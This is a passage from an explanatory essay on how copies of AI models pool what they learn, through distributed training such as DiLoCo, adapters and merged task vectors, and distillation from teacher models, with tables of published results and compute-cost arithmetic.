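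Better training methods may raise the limit further. The formula gives 1.2 million tokens per batch for a run of 10.4 billion tokens, but with the method in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the lowest achievable loss stayed within 0.004 for batches of up to 2 million tokens. Small batches aren't always best, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model.

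### Averaging less often

Copies that average at every step need very fast connections. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the training of a model with 10 billion weights across several data centers. The links between the centers had to carry about 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. If the copies trained separately for 100 steps between exchanges, 1.4 gigabits per second was enough.

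Federated learning works in this second way. It suits devices such as phones, each of which can train on its owner's data and upload only the change in its weights. A keyboard app can thus improve its word suggestions without collecting what people type. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the approach to language models. Their method has four steps:

1. Every copy starts from the same weights.
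2. Each copy trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the system averages these differences.
4. The system treats the average as if it were a gradient and takes one "outer" step, which also carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds (momentum). All the copies receive the new weights and begin again.

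With eight copies, DiLoCo performed as well as averaging at every step while communicating 500 times less. But averaging the copies' results now only approximates what one learner would have done with all the data, because after their first separate step the copies calculate their gradients from different weights.

Charles and colleagues measured the cost of the approximation. They trained models of different sizes on 20 tokens per weight for all but one of the sizes, with H = 30, and divided the same data among one to eight copies. A lower loss is better:

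| Weights | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

In the larger models, DiLoCo with two copies beat ordinary training, but DiLoCo with one copy, which has nothing to pool, did at least as well. The gain comes from the outer step with its momentum rather than from pooling. For a fixed amount of data, dividing the work among more copies either left the loss the same or raised it. Using eight copies instead of ordinary training raised the loss by 3.9% in a model with 35 million weights, and this increase shrank with model size, to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than ordinary training, so it could finish in fewer steps.

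Newer versions also let the copies run at different speeds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research divided each model into 24 pieces and had a central program average one piece at every step, using whichever copies were ready. Eight such copies matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion weights. The team then simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the decoupled copies, and their average scores on text tasks were almost the same (69.7 and 69.8).

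Another of the team's experiments isolates the saving in time. The team trained a model with 2 billion weights using four copies, but raised the number to 16 for half of the computation. With the same total computation and data, training took 38% less time, and the average text score changed only from 60.6 to 60.7. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method was also used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and it matched training in a single data center.

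The participants don't have to belong to one organization. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet, and anyone with at least eight suitable chips could join. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then uploaded a compressed update, and a program checked whether the update reduced the error on small samples of data. The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, at 80.6 against 84.3. The two models learned from different mixtures of data, so the comparison can't show which way of training needs less data, but it does show that pooling works over slow connections at this scale.

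### When the copies see different data

Hinton's agents look at different datasets, which makes separate training harder. Suppose one copy's data gives an error of w² for a single weight w, and another's gives 3(w − 4)². The total error is lowest at w = 3, because the second error rises three times as steeply around its minimum. If the copies average their weights after every small step, w moves to 3. If each copy trains until it has minimized its own error, one stops at 0 and the other at 4, and their average is 2. The total error there is 16 instead of 12. Repeating the cycle of training and averaging doesn't help, because each copy returns to its own optimum.

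Douillard and colleagues found DiLoCo very robust to differences in the copies' data, but other experiments have found that performance suffers. *HALoS* (2025) trained a small model to predict the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays, giving the lines of different roles to different copies. The system reached 50% accuracy 1.6 times as fast as an earlier method. Adding momentum to the shared model kept that speed but lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, because the momentum averaged conflicting updates. In *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), performance dropped slightly when three copies learned classification tasks from data with different proportions of each answer.

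Delay makes the problem worse, because a slow copy calculates its update from weights that the others have already replaced. *HeLoCo* (2026) tested a correction for late updates. With the correction, the final loss was 7.35 when machines of different speeds trained on similar data, and 7.91 when they trained on different data. A standard momentum method without the correction reached 8.29 on the different data. These losses are all very high for a language model, so the result is weak evidence about fully trained ones.

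Sharing more often reduces the conflict but uses more bandwidth. Mixing the data before training would avoid the conflict altogether, if the data can be moved. A lab with one big collection of text can do this easily, but it is hard for a hospital, a phone or a company that wants to keep its records private. Developers can also combine models after training them separately for much longer, which requires other methods.

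### A trillion bits against a hundred

Hinton also compares how much information people and AI copies can exchange. He estimates that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits. In an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weight changes. That is ten billion times as much as a sentence carries, so a person speaking one sentence every five seconds would have to talk nonstop for about 1,600 years to match one exchange.

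This comparison is right about the channels, and it explains why copies can stay identical while studying different things. But it is misleading about how much each copy learns. The size of the message depends on the number of weights and not on what the copy has learned, so a copy that has studied one tax return sends as many numbers as one that has studied a million.

Most of those bits are also unnecessary. A full update to Covenant-72B at 32 bits per weight would take 2.3 trillion bits. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced the compression method, SparseLoCo, which divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each, and sends 2 bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. Each copy stores most of what it left out and adds it to its next update. The compressed message is about 16 billion bits, less than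 a hundredth of the original, and participants sent one only every 30 steps.

The text in a batch limits how much information the copies can gain by exchanging updates. A batch of 30 million tokens, at about 17 bits each, contains roughly half a billion bits, so a trillion-bit exchange based on it is about 2,000 times as large as the text. Copies with the same weights would calculate the same update from the same text, so the update adds no information beyond the text. The copies exchange updates to avoid repeating one another's calculations.

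Counting bits has the opposite fault for people, because it understates how much they learn. "The filing deadline is now May 1" is a short message, but it can change how an accountant handles every client, because she already knows what a deadline is and what happens if a client misses one. We would have to test a person or an AI on the task before and after learning to find out how much either has gained.

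### Learning on the job

The copies described so far split up existing data. Deployed copies also produce new data as they work, and a developer could pool that too. The developer could collect records of what every instance tried and how each attempt turned out, train one model on them, and copy that model back to every instance, without having to average any weights.

Game-playing programs already learn from pooled experience on a large scale. McCandlish and colleagues describe OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, which played tens of thousands of copies of the game at once and used more than a million moments of play in each batch. Such large batches helped because feedback from a game is noisy. Chance affects the result, and a win doesn't show which of thousands of earlier moves contributed to it. Many jobs also give noisy feedback, so a large number of copies could usefully contribute to each update,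 but only because each experience provides so little information.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger thezvi's reply to an essay by Patel, quotes his argument that AI needs continual learning, the ability to keep improving with practice as an employee does. Patel thinks that once AI has this ability, there might be "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion", even without further algorithmic progress, as the AI combines the on-the-job experience of all its copies. A million copies working around the clock would accumulate 24 million hours of experience a day, equal to 300 human careers of 80,000 hours each.

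The phrase "without further algorithmic progress" applies only after someone has solved continual learning, which may itself require new algorithms. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, said in September 2025 that making full use of experience would require continual learning and meta-learning "which we don't yet have", according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Patel gave even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research. In *AI 2027*, the lab starts with a cruder method, training the model further on recent work experience every week and later every day.

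Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that ordinary trial-and-error training could already resemble human learning on the job. He thinks current AI is worse at it as a matter of degree, because it learns less from each update and is less reliable at judging whether it has done well. Pooling helps with the first weakness, since a million copies can supply the extra attempts. It helps much less with the second, because averaging cancels mistakes that differ between copies, and identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. If they all accept a tax return with the same hidden error, pooling reinforces the error in all of them.

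Slow feedback is another limit. Patel points out that an AI may have to work on a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it has done the task correctly. More copies can make more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes two hours. Suppose a skill takes at least 1,000 rounds of trying, getting the result and updating. With two-hour feedback, the rounds take 83 days, however many copies take part. If each result takes a month to arrive, they take 83 years. A developer can reduce the number of rounds by making several updates from each set of results, but results from an older version of the model become less useful as the model changes. thezvi answers that most long tasks consist of shorter ones with quick checks. For taxes, a program can check immediately whether the AI has opened the right form or copied a number correctly. Quick checks work less well for choosing a business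 strategy, because every step can look sensible and the plan can still fail.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a broader objection to the idea that AI could quickly become superhuman at everything inside a data center. He argues that for most tasks, the records a model would need for practice don't exist. The internet has plenty of advice on raising money for a company, but no step-by-step records of the negotiations comparable to the public code that models learn programming from. Better sample efficiency can't help a learner that has no data. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because the outcome often depends on what customers or rivals want, which is unknown until they act. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test.

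Reed counts Patel's idea as a version of his own, because both expect the missing experience to come from AI at work throughout the economy. Some forecasters instead expect most of the progress to happen inside the labs. If Reed and Patel are right, pooling would be very valuable, but it would depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI and whether they let the developer use what the copies learn there. For some tasks, workers could record themselves before any AI does the job, as in an example from Forethought. But a recording of other people's work doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had tried something else.

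## Sharing weight changes: adapters and merged models

Copies that pool their updates have to stay in contact while they learn. A company can also let each copy finish training alone and then share only what the training changed. Suppose the tax company starts from a general language model, called the base, and trains one copy on tax returns and another on payroll. It now has two specialists. Subtracting the base's weights from the tax specialist's weights gives a list of changes, with one number for every weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this list a task vector:

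task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

A task vector lists how much each of a model's weights changed during training. A weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.53 during the tax training has an entry of 0.03. Anyone who has the base model can add the task vector to its weights to get the tax specialist. Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

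### Adapters

A full task vector has as many numbers as the model, so sending it saves nothing over sending the specialist. The method in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, produces a much smaller file by limiting what training can change. Each layer of a network stores its weights in a matrix, a grid with a row for every output and a column for every input. The method leaves the base matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the change:

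W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a fixed scale. In a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 8,192 numbers and B has 8,192 rows of 16. That makes 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% of the full matrix. The adapter consists of one such pair for each matrix the developer wants to change. If the same ratio held throughout a model with 70 billion weights, the adapter would take up about 550 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the full model. A link of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the adapter in about half a second and the full model in about two minutes.

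The restriction could also limit what the model learns. A condenses the layer's 8,192 inputs into 16 numbers, and B spreads those over the 8,192 outputs, so the adapter can respond to only 16 independent patterns in each layer's input. This is often enough. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in five skills with both adapters and full fine-tuning, and the adapters scored within 1.4 points of full fine-tuning on every test. The adapters saved little training time, because the specialists learned by trial and error and most of each training step went to generating attempts, which takes about as long with an adapter. An adapter makes a skill much easier to store and send, but learning the skill can take almost as long as it does with full fine-tuning.

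One server can offer many skills by keeping one copy of the base in memory alongside the adapters. For each request, it calculates the base layer's output and adds the right adapter's contribution, which takes 0.39% more arithmetic for a matrix of this size. Tax and payroll requests can go through the base together, and only the small extra step differs. A hundred full fine-tunes of the 70-billion-weight model would take 14 terabytes, while the base and a hundred adapters need about 195 gigabytes. A company that needs only one skill can avoid the extra step by adding the adapter's changes to the base weights once and running the result as an ordinary model, as *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) explains.

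An adapter is useful only with the base on which the company trained it. Each column of A multiplies one input. Suppose the 500th input to a layer is strong when the text mentions a dependent child, and the tax training set the 500th column to use that. In an unrelated model, the 500th input might be strong for text in French, and the adapter would react to the wrong thing. If the layers have different sizes, the server can't do the addition at all. An old adapter may still work on a new version of the same base, but it is likely to work less well the more the developer has changed the base. The company can therefore spread the cost of an adapter only over users of one base, and only until a new base replaces it.

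### Why adding weight changes can work

A client who asks how to tax a payroll bonus needs both specialists at once. The company could try to put both skills into one model by adding their task vectors:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

Developers usually choose the strength λ by testing several values. With n specialists, setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average of their weights.

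Averaging the weights of two good networks could produce a useless one, because a network's output depends on its weights in complicated ways. The usual explanation for why merging works is that the specialists started from the same weights and didn't move far. We can picture the error as the height of a landscape where each location is one setting of the weights. Pre-training leaves the base model in a wide valley, and fine-tuning moves it only a short distance, so a point between two specialists is still in the valley. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Model soups* by fine-tuning the image model CLIP twice from the same weights and measuring the error across the plane through the base and the two results. The error formed a single valley, and the lowest point often lay between the two fine-tuned models.

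The directions of the changes matter too. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared the task vectors of two specialists using their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine was between 0.06 and 0.10, compared with about 0.8 for two versions of the same specialist saved at different times in training. When two vectors are at right angles, adding one doesn't move the model along the other, so there is less reason to expect the second skill to undo the first. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) also reports a related pattern inside the network, where adding two task vectors to a base model produces internal signals that are roughly a combination of those in the two specialists.

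Models that different developers trained from scratch usually can't be averaged, even if they have the same design and are equally good. For example, a tiny network with two hidden units can calculate taxable income. In one model, unit 1 passes on the client's income with an output weight of 1, and unit 2 passes on the deductions with an output weight of −1, so the output is income minus deductions. In a second model, training happened to give the units the opposite roles, so unit 1 passes on deductions with a weight of −1 and unit 2 passes on income with a weight of 1. Both models are correct, but averaging them makes both output weights 0, so the averaged network calculates a taxable income of zero for every client.

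The units in a larger network can be rearranged in far more ways without changing what the network does. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculated about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units. Two separate training runs will almost certainly end in different arrangements, which puts the models in different valleys with a ridge of higher error between them. Ainsworth and colleagues rearranged one model's units to match the other's as closely as possible. This removed the ridge between two image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. On the larger ImageNet collection it only lowered the ridge, and they also constructed networks for which no rearrangement removes it. Specialists trained from the same base model mostly avoid the problem, because each unit starts with the same role in all of them.

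### When two skills change the same weight

Task vectors at right angles overall can still conflict at individual weights. Suppose skill A changes two weights by (0.8, 0.1) and skill B changes them by (−0.6, 0.9). Averaging the changes gives (0.1, 0.5). A's main change has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.1, so the merged model may have lost most of skill A. Adding the changes instead gives (0.2, 1.0), which restores B's main change but leaves only a quarter of A's.

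Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two causes of this loss. Skills can push a weight in opposite directions, as with the first weight here, or a change that matters to one skill can be diluted by tiny, unimportant changes from the others, as with the second. Their method responds in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes and setting the rest to zero. In the example, this removes A's change of 0.1.
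2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes. For the first weight, 0.8 − 0.6 is positive, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the nonzero changes that have the chosen sign. This gives 0.8 for the first weight and 0.9 for the second.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Skill B | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Plain average | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After trimming and choosing signs | 0.8 | 0.9 |

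The merged model now includes each skill's largest change in full. But skill B's own change lowers the first weight by 0.6, and the merged model raises it by 0.8. If that weight is important to B, the merged model could be worse at B than the plain average was.

The method therefore relies on most changes being unimportant, and Yadav and colleagues found that they are. Across eleven language tasks, specialist models that kept only the largest 20% of their changes did about as well as those that kept all of them. Reversing the signs of those large changes badly damaged performance, while reversing the other 80% made little difference. The hard part is choosing the right signs. In one experiment, the merged model scored 66.4, compared with 73.1 for a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks. Using the signs from the jointly trained model raised the merged model's score to 72.0. This shortcut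 has no practical use, because a company with a jointly trained model has no need to merge.

DARE, another common method, deletes weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps a fifth of each task vector's changes and multiplies them by five, each vector has the same effect on average, but two skills overlap on only about 4% of the weights.

### The first experiments

In the earliest of these studies, all the models had learned the same task. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and throw the others away. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the weights of several versions. They built a "soup" from 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, adding one model at a time and keeping it only if accuracy on separate test images did not fall. The soup classified 81.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 80.4% for the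 best single copy. A soup of larger models reached 90.94%, then a record. The gain was small, but it came from training the developer had already done.

Ilharco and colleagues then combined different skills. They fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of eight kinds of image, including traffic signs, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. When they added two task vectors, the merged model kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. When they added all eight, the best merged model kept 91.2%. They also showed that strangers could share skills this way. For each of four text tasks, they searched 427 compatible models published by other people and added the most helpful task vector to their own specialist, which raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

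Yadav and colleagues compared merging with joint training, in which one model learns from all the data together. On seven language tasks, separate specialists based on the model T5-large averaged 88.8 and a jointly trained model averaged 88.1. Merging the specialists by plain averaging scored 59.6, and the merging method that Yadav and colleagues proposed scored 76.9. On eight image tasks with a larger version of CLIP, the specialists scored 94.2, joint training 93.5 and the proposed method 86.0. By 2023, merging could therefore put seven or eight skills into one model without further training, but the merged models scored 7.5 to 11.2 points lower than jointly trained ones.

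### How much of each skill survives

Each skill tends to get worse as a developer merges more of them. With two tasks, Yadav and colleagues found almost no loss in performance for their own method or for adding task vectors, but a 10% drop for plain averaging. All three methods lost more performance as the number of tasks grew. *DivMerge* (2025) reports the same decline between two and seven tasks.

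The largest study of merging seems to contradict this. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Their specialists covered nine subjects in math, science and programming. The prediction error fell as they merged more specialists, following the formula

error = floor + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists and the other terms are constants for a given model size. Six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement that nine gave. But Wang and colleagues measured the error on all nine subjects, including those for which the merged model had no specialist. With k = 1, eight of the nine subjects are missing. Adding a specialist fills a gap, and this can lower the average error even if the specialists already in the merge lose some of their skill. Yadav and colleagues tested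 each model only on the skills that had gone into it, so they saw the loss without the benefit of wider coverage.

Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of merging method matters less in large models. For a 32-billion-weight model merged from eight specialists, the errors of plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE were within about 2% of one another. They conclude that merging approaches the performance of joint training with a negligible amount of computing, but that amount excludes the computing used to train the specialists.

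Wu and colleagues included it. They trained two models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on math, science, coding, following instructions and using software tools. They then compared five separate specialists, a merged model made by adding the five task vectors with λ = 0.6, and a model trained on a mixture of all the data. These are the results for the smaller model on one test of each skill:

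| Skill | Base | Specialist | Merged | Joint training | Share of the specialist's gain that the merged model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 160% |
| Science | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 124% |
| Coding | 59.6 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 105% |
| Following instructions | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 57% |
| Using tools | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 95% |

The merged model beat the specialists in math and science because those skills help each other. Training only on math raised the science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model with 8 billion weights. Adding a math specialist and a coding specialist together raised the math score from 19.0 to 23.6 and the coding score from 38.5 to 43.7.

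Instruction following gained nothing from the other skills. Its task vector was almost at right angles to theirs, and with λ = 0.6 the merged model moved only about 60% of the way along it, which is close to the share of the improvement that survived. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because tool use also gained nothing from the other skills and kept 95% of its improvement. Joint training did no better at instruction following. Only 19% of its examples covered that skill, so the model was trained on it less than the specialist was. Averaged over all eight tests, merging scored 1.4 points higher than joint training in the smaller model and 0.9 points lower in the larger one.

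McClendon also found similar results for merged and jointly trained models, but the test could have missed a real difference. One specialist was trained on easier tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and another on harder ones. Of 168 new tasks, a jointly trained model completed 27 and two merged versions of the specialists completed 26 and 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the joint model averaged 0.54 and the merged ones about 0.45, which was also below the better specialist's 0.52. McClendon warns against reading much into the partial scores because each model was trained only once and the ranking changed with the measure. The similar completion counts are uncertain for the same reasons.

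Average scores can also hide lost abilities, since a merged model may solve new problems while failing ones that a specialist model could solve. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) therefore counts how many of the problems each specialist solved the merged model can still solve. A company that depends on particular tasks would need this check before replacing its specialist models.

Making the specialists better doesn't always improve the merged model. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), longer training raised the average accuracy of text specialists from 78.2% to 81.9%, but models merged from them lost at least 2.4 points. However, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), a later study of larger language models, recommends training each specialist past the point where it performs best on its own if the merging method discards most of the weight changes. In both cases,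 the best specialist to use alone may not be the best one to merge, so a company that wants to do both might have to train two versions.

### Merging in large models

Several developers have merged large models. Cohere, which makes AI for businesses, describes its process in *Command A* (2025). Separate teams started from the same instruction-following model and trained specialists in areas such as coding, math, safety and long documents. Cohere merged the specialists once after training them on example answers and again after training them on people's preferences between answers. It used weighted averages and adjusted each specialist's weighting by hand, because more complex methods brought no significant improvement. Cohere reports that the merged model performed nearly as well as the specialists in several areas.

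The main benefit for Cohere was organizational, because each team could choose its own data and training settings, and Cohere could rebalance the skills without retraining the whole model. But the specialist models sometimes damaged one another's skills when merged, occasionally just because their training examples were formatted differently. Cohere added some data from other areas to each specialist's training and concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was. It tracked about 500 performance measures, so testing each merged candidate took far more computing than creating it. The final model also needed another round of training to repair flaws that merging had introduced.

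*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes merging specialist models for math, coding and tool use. The developers scaled the task vectors to similar sizes, dropped some changes at random, and removed those that went against the majority. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that handles a company's internal requests. Its developers chose merging after joint training had repeatedly made the model worse at following instructions. The jointly trained model had improved on the other goals but followed strict requirements less closely.

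Other developers combine skills by training a single model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites Nemotron 3 Nano as an example of joint training, which lets the model keep practicing every skill but requires a more complicated training system. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiMo Flash V2 were instead each trained using the outputs or feedback of specialist models.

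### The cost of the specialists

Merging takes minutes, but someone has to train the specialists first. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, this made merging a less efficient use of training compute than joint training. The five smaller specialists took 5,220 GPU-hours (hours of work by one training chip), 1.7 times the 3,042 used for joint training. For the larger model, merging used 1.5 times as much compute.

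Merging can still use less compute over time. The specialists took an average of 1,044 GPU-hours each. If one skill needs an update, merging requires retraining only that specialist, while joint training may require repeating the whole run. If it does, the total after one update is 6,264 GPU-hours for merging and 6,084 for joint training. After two updates, it is 7,308 for merging and 9,126 for joint training. This advantage disappears if the joint model can learn the update with a little extra training and without forgetting its other skills.

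Merging doesn't improve sample efficiency either, because each specialist still has to learn from its own examples. The closest thing to an exception is using a merged model as a starting point, since a new learner can then need fewer examples of its own because it benefits from the specialists' examples. Yadav and colleagues merged specialists in seven language tasks and then trained the result on an eighth, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 80.1, compared with 66.4 for training the ordinary base model on the same examples. However, one of the seven tasks was very similar to the eighth, and on a different eighth task the merged model did slightly worse than the base.

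Merging helps most when training compute is measured per instance. Suppose the company runs 10,000 instances, with 2,000 using each of the five specialists. Each instance has one skill, and its share of the training is 1,044/2,000, or about 0.52 GPU-hours. If all 10,000 run the merged model, each instance's share is still about 0.52 GPU-hours (5,220/10,000), but it has five skills, minus whatever merging has lost. Joint training would lower the share to 0.30 GPU-hours. Merging is better than joint training when the specialists already exist, or when their owners can share weights but not data.

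Population learning speed also improves. Five teams or companies can train specialists at the same time without exchanging anything until the end, and then every instance can have all five skills within minutes. The total time depends on how long the slowest specialist takes to train and how long the company needs to test the result. This requires a common base model. When the tax company moves to an unrelated model, its adapters and task vectors no longer work, and it can carry over only the training data and whatever the old specialists can write down.

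## Passing skills through outputs and text: distillation, skill files and shared memory

When the tax company moves to an unrelated base model, its old specialist can still prepare returns, and the new model can learn by imitating them. This is distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the method for digital models in 2015. Hinton also argues that "mortal" analog machines could pass on their knowledge only by such imitation. Distillation takes far more work than copying a file, and some of the skill is often lost, but the student can differ from the teacher in size and design.

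### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In the simplest version, the old specialist prepares 100,000 returns and the new model trains on them as if accountants had written them. A richer version also uses the probabilities behind the teacher's words. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. Suppose both models are partway through the sentence "The laptop is ___ deductible":

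| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| partly | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| fully | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training text contains only the word the writer chose, so the target is 1 for "partly" and 0 for every other word. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole column of probabilities, so the student can also learn that "fully" is more plausible than "not", which it couldn't learn from the finished sentence.

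The loss compares the two columns:

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. In the example the loss is 0.887. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0.802, the lowest possible with this teacher. The difference of 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink this difference.

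Distillation works between models that can't be merged because the formula contains no weights. The company couldn't average the weights of the two tiny networks that calculate taxable income, but the networks give the same answer for every client, so it could train either one on the other's outputs.

Comparing two models' probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that five specialists trained from one base model can be both merged and distilled token by token because they share a design and vocabulary. However, some methods can distill between models that split text into different tokens, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Training on the teacher's finished text doesn't require a shared vocabulary at all.

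### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student model trained on text written by its teacher sees only situations that the teacher reached. If the student makes an early mistake, it is soon in a situation that the text never covered, and its errors can build up. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the student to a chess beginner who watches a grandmaster and sees excellent moves, but in positions that the beginner will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the student learns from its own games but finds out only whether it won.

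On-policy distillation is more like having a coach who grades every move:

1. The student attempts a task.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to write that token at that point.
3. Each token gets a penalty of ln q − ln p, where q is the student's probability for it and p is the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive penalty less likely and those with a negative penalty more likely.

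If the student wrote that the laptop is "fully" deductible, the penalty would be ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. For "partly" it would be −0.34, which acts as a reward. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic without considering that ice melts. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the preceding tokens.

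Thinking Machines measured how much computing distillation saves by training a model with 8 billion weights on math through reinforcement learning, then distilling the result into a fresh copy of the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps and distillation fewer than 10. Each distillation step also took less computing, so the total was 50 to 100 times lower. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for strategies that work, while the student has to learn only the one that was found. In another test, a student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single math problem and roughly matched its teacher on a set of competition problems.

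Unlike exact copying, distillation can therefore lower the training compute that a later learner needs. But the student avoids the search only because the teacher has already done it. Learning from one problem also does not show that the student has become as sample-efficient as a person, because the teacher graded every token of the 5,120 attempts, and those grades reflected what it had learned from many other problems.

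Qwen3's developers, who make a family of Chinese models, found a similar saving. According to Thinking Machines, on-policy distillation from a larger model took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought a small model to 74.4% on a math competition, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that every lab it covers justifies the method by pointing out that a teacher can give feedback on each token, while a reward is one number for the whole attempt. These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

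### Who pays for the teacher

Including that cost can reverse the result. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation as a replacement for ordinary pre-training. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They distilled six teachers into students of many sizes in one set of experiments, and varied the teacher for four fixed student sizes in another.

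They then fitted a formula that uses the student's size, the amount of text it trains on, and the teacher's loss to predict the student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on the teacher's loss. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student because its predictions became too hard for the weaker student to imitate, an effect known as the capacity gap.

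The computing for one distilled student has three parts, roughly:

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. If a student with 1 billion weights trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion weights and trained on 140 billion tokens, the three terms are 0.6 × 10²¹, 1.4 × 10²¹ and 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total would be enough to train the student without a teacher on 13 times as much text.

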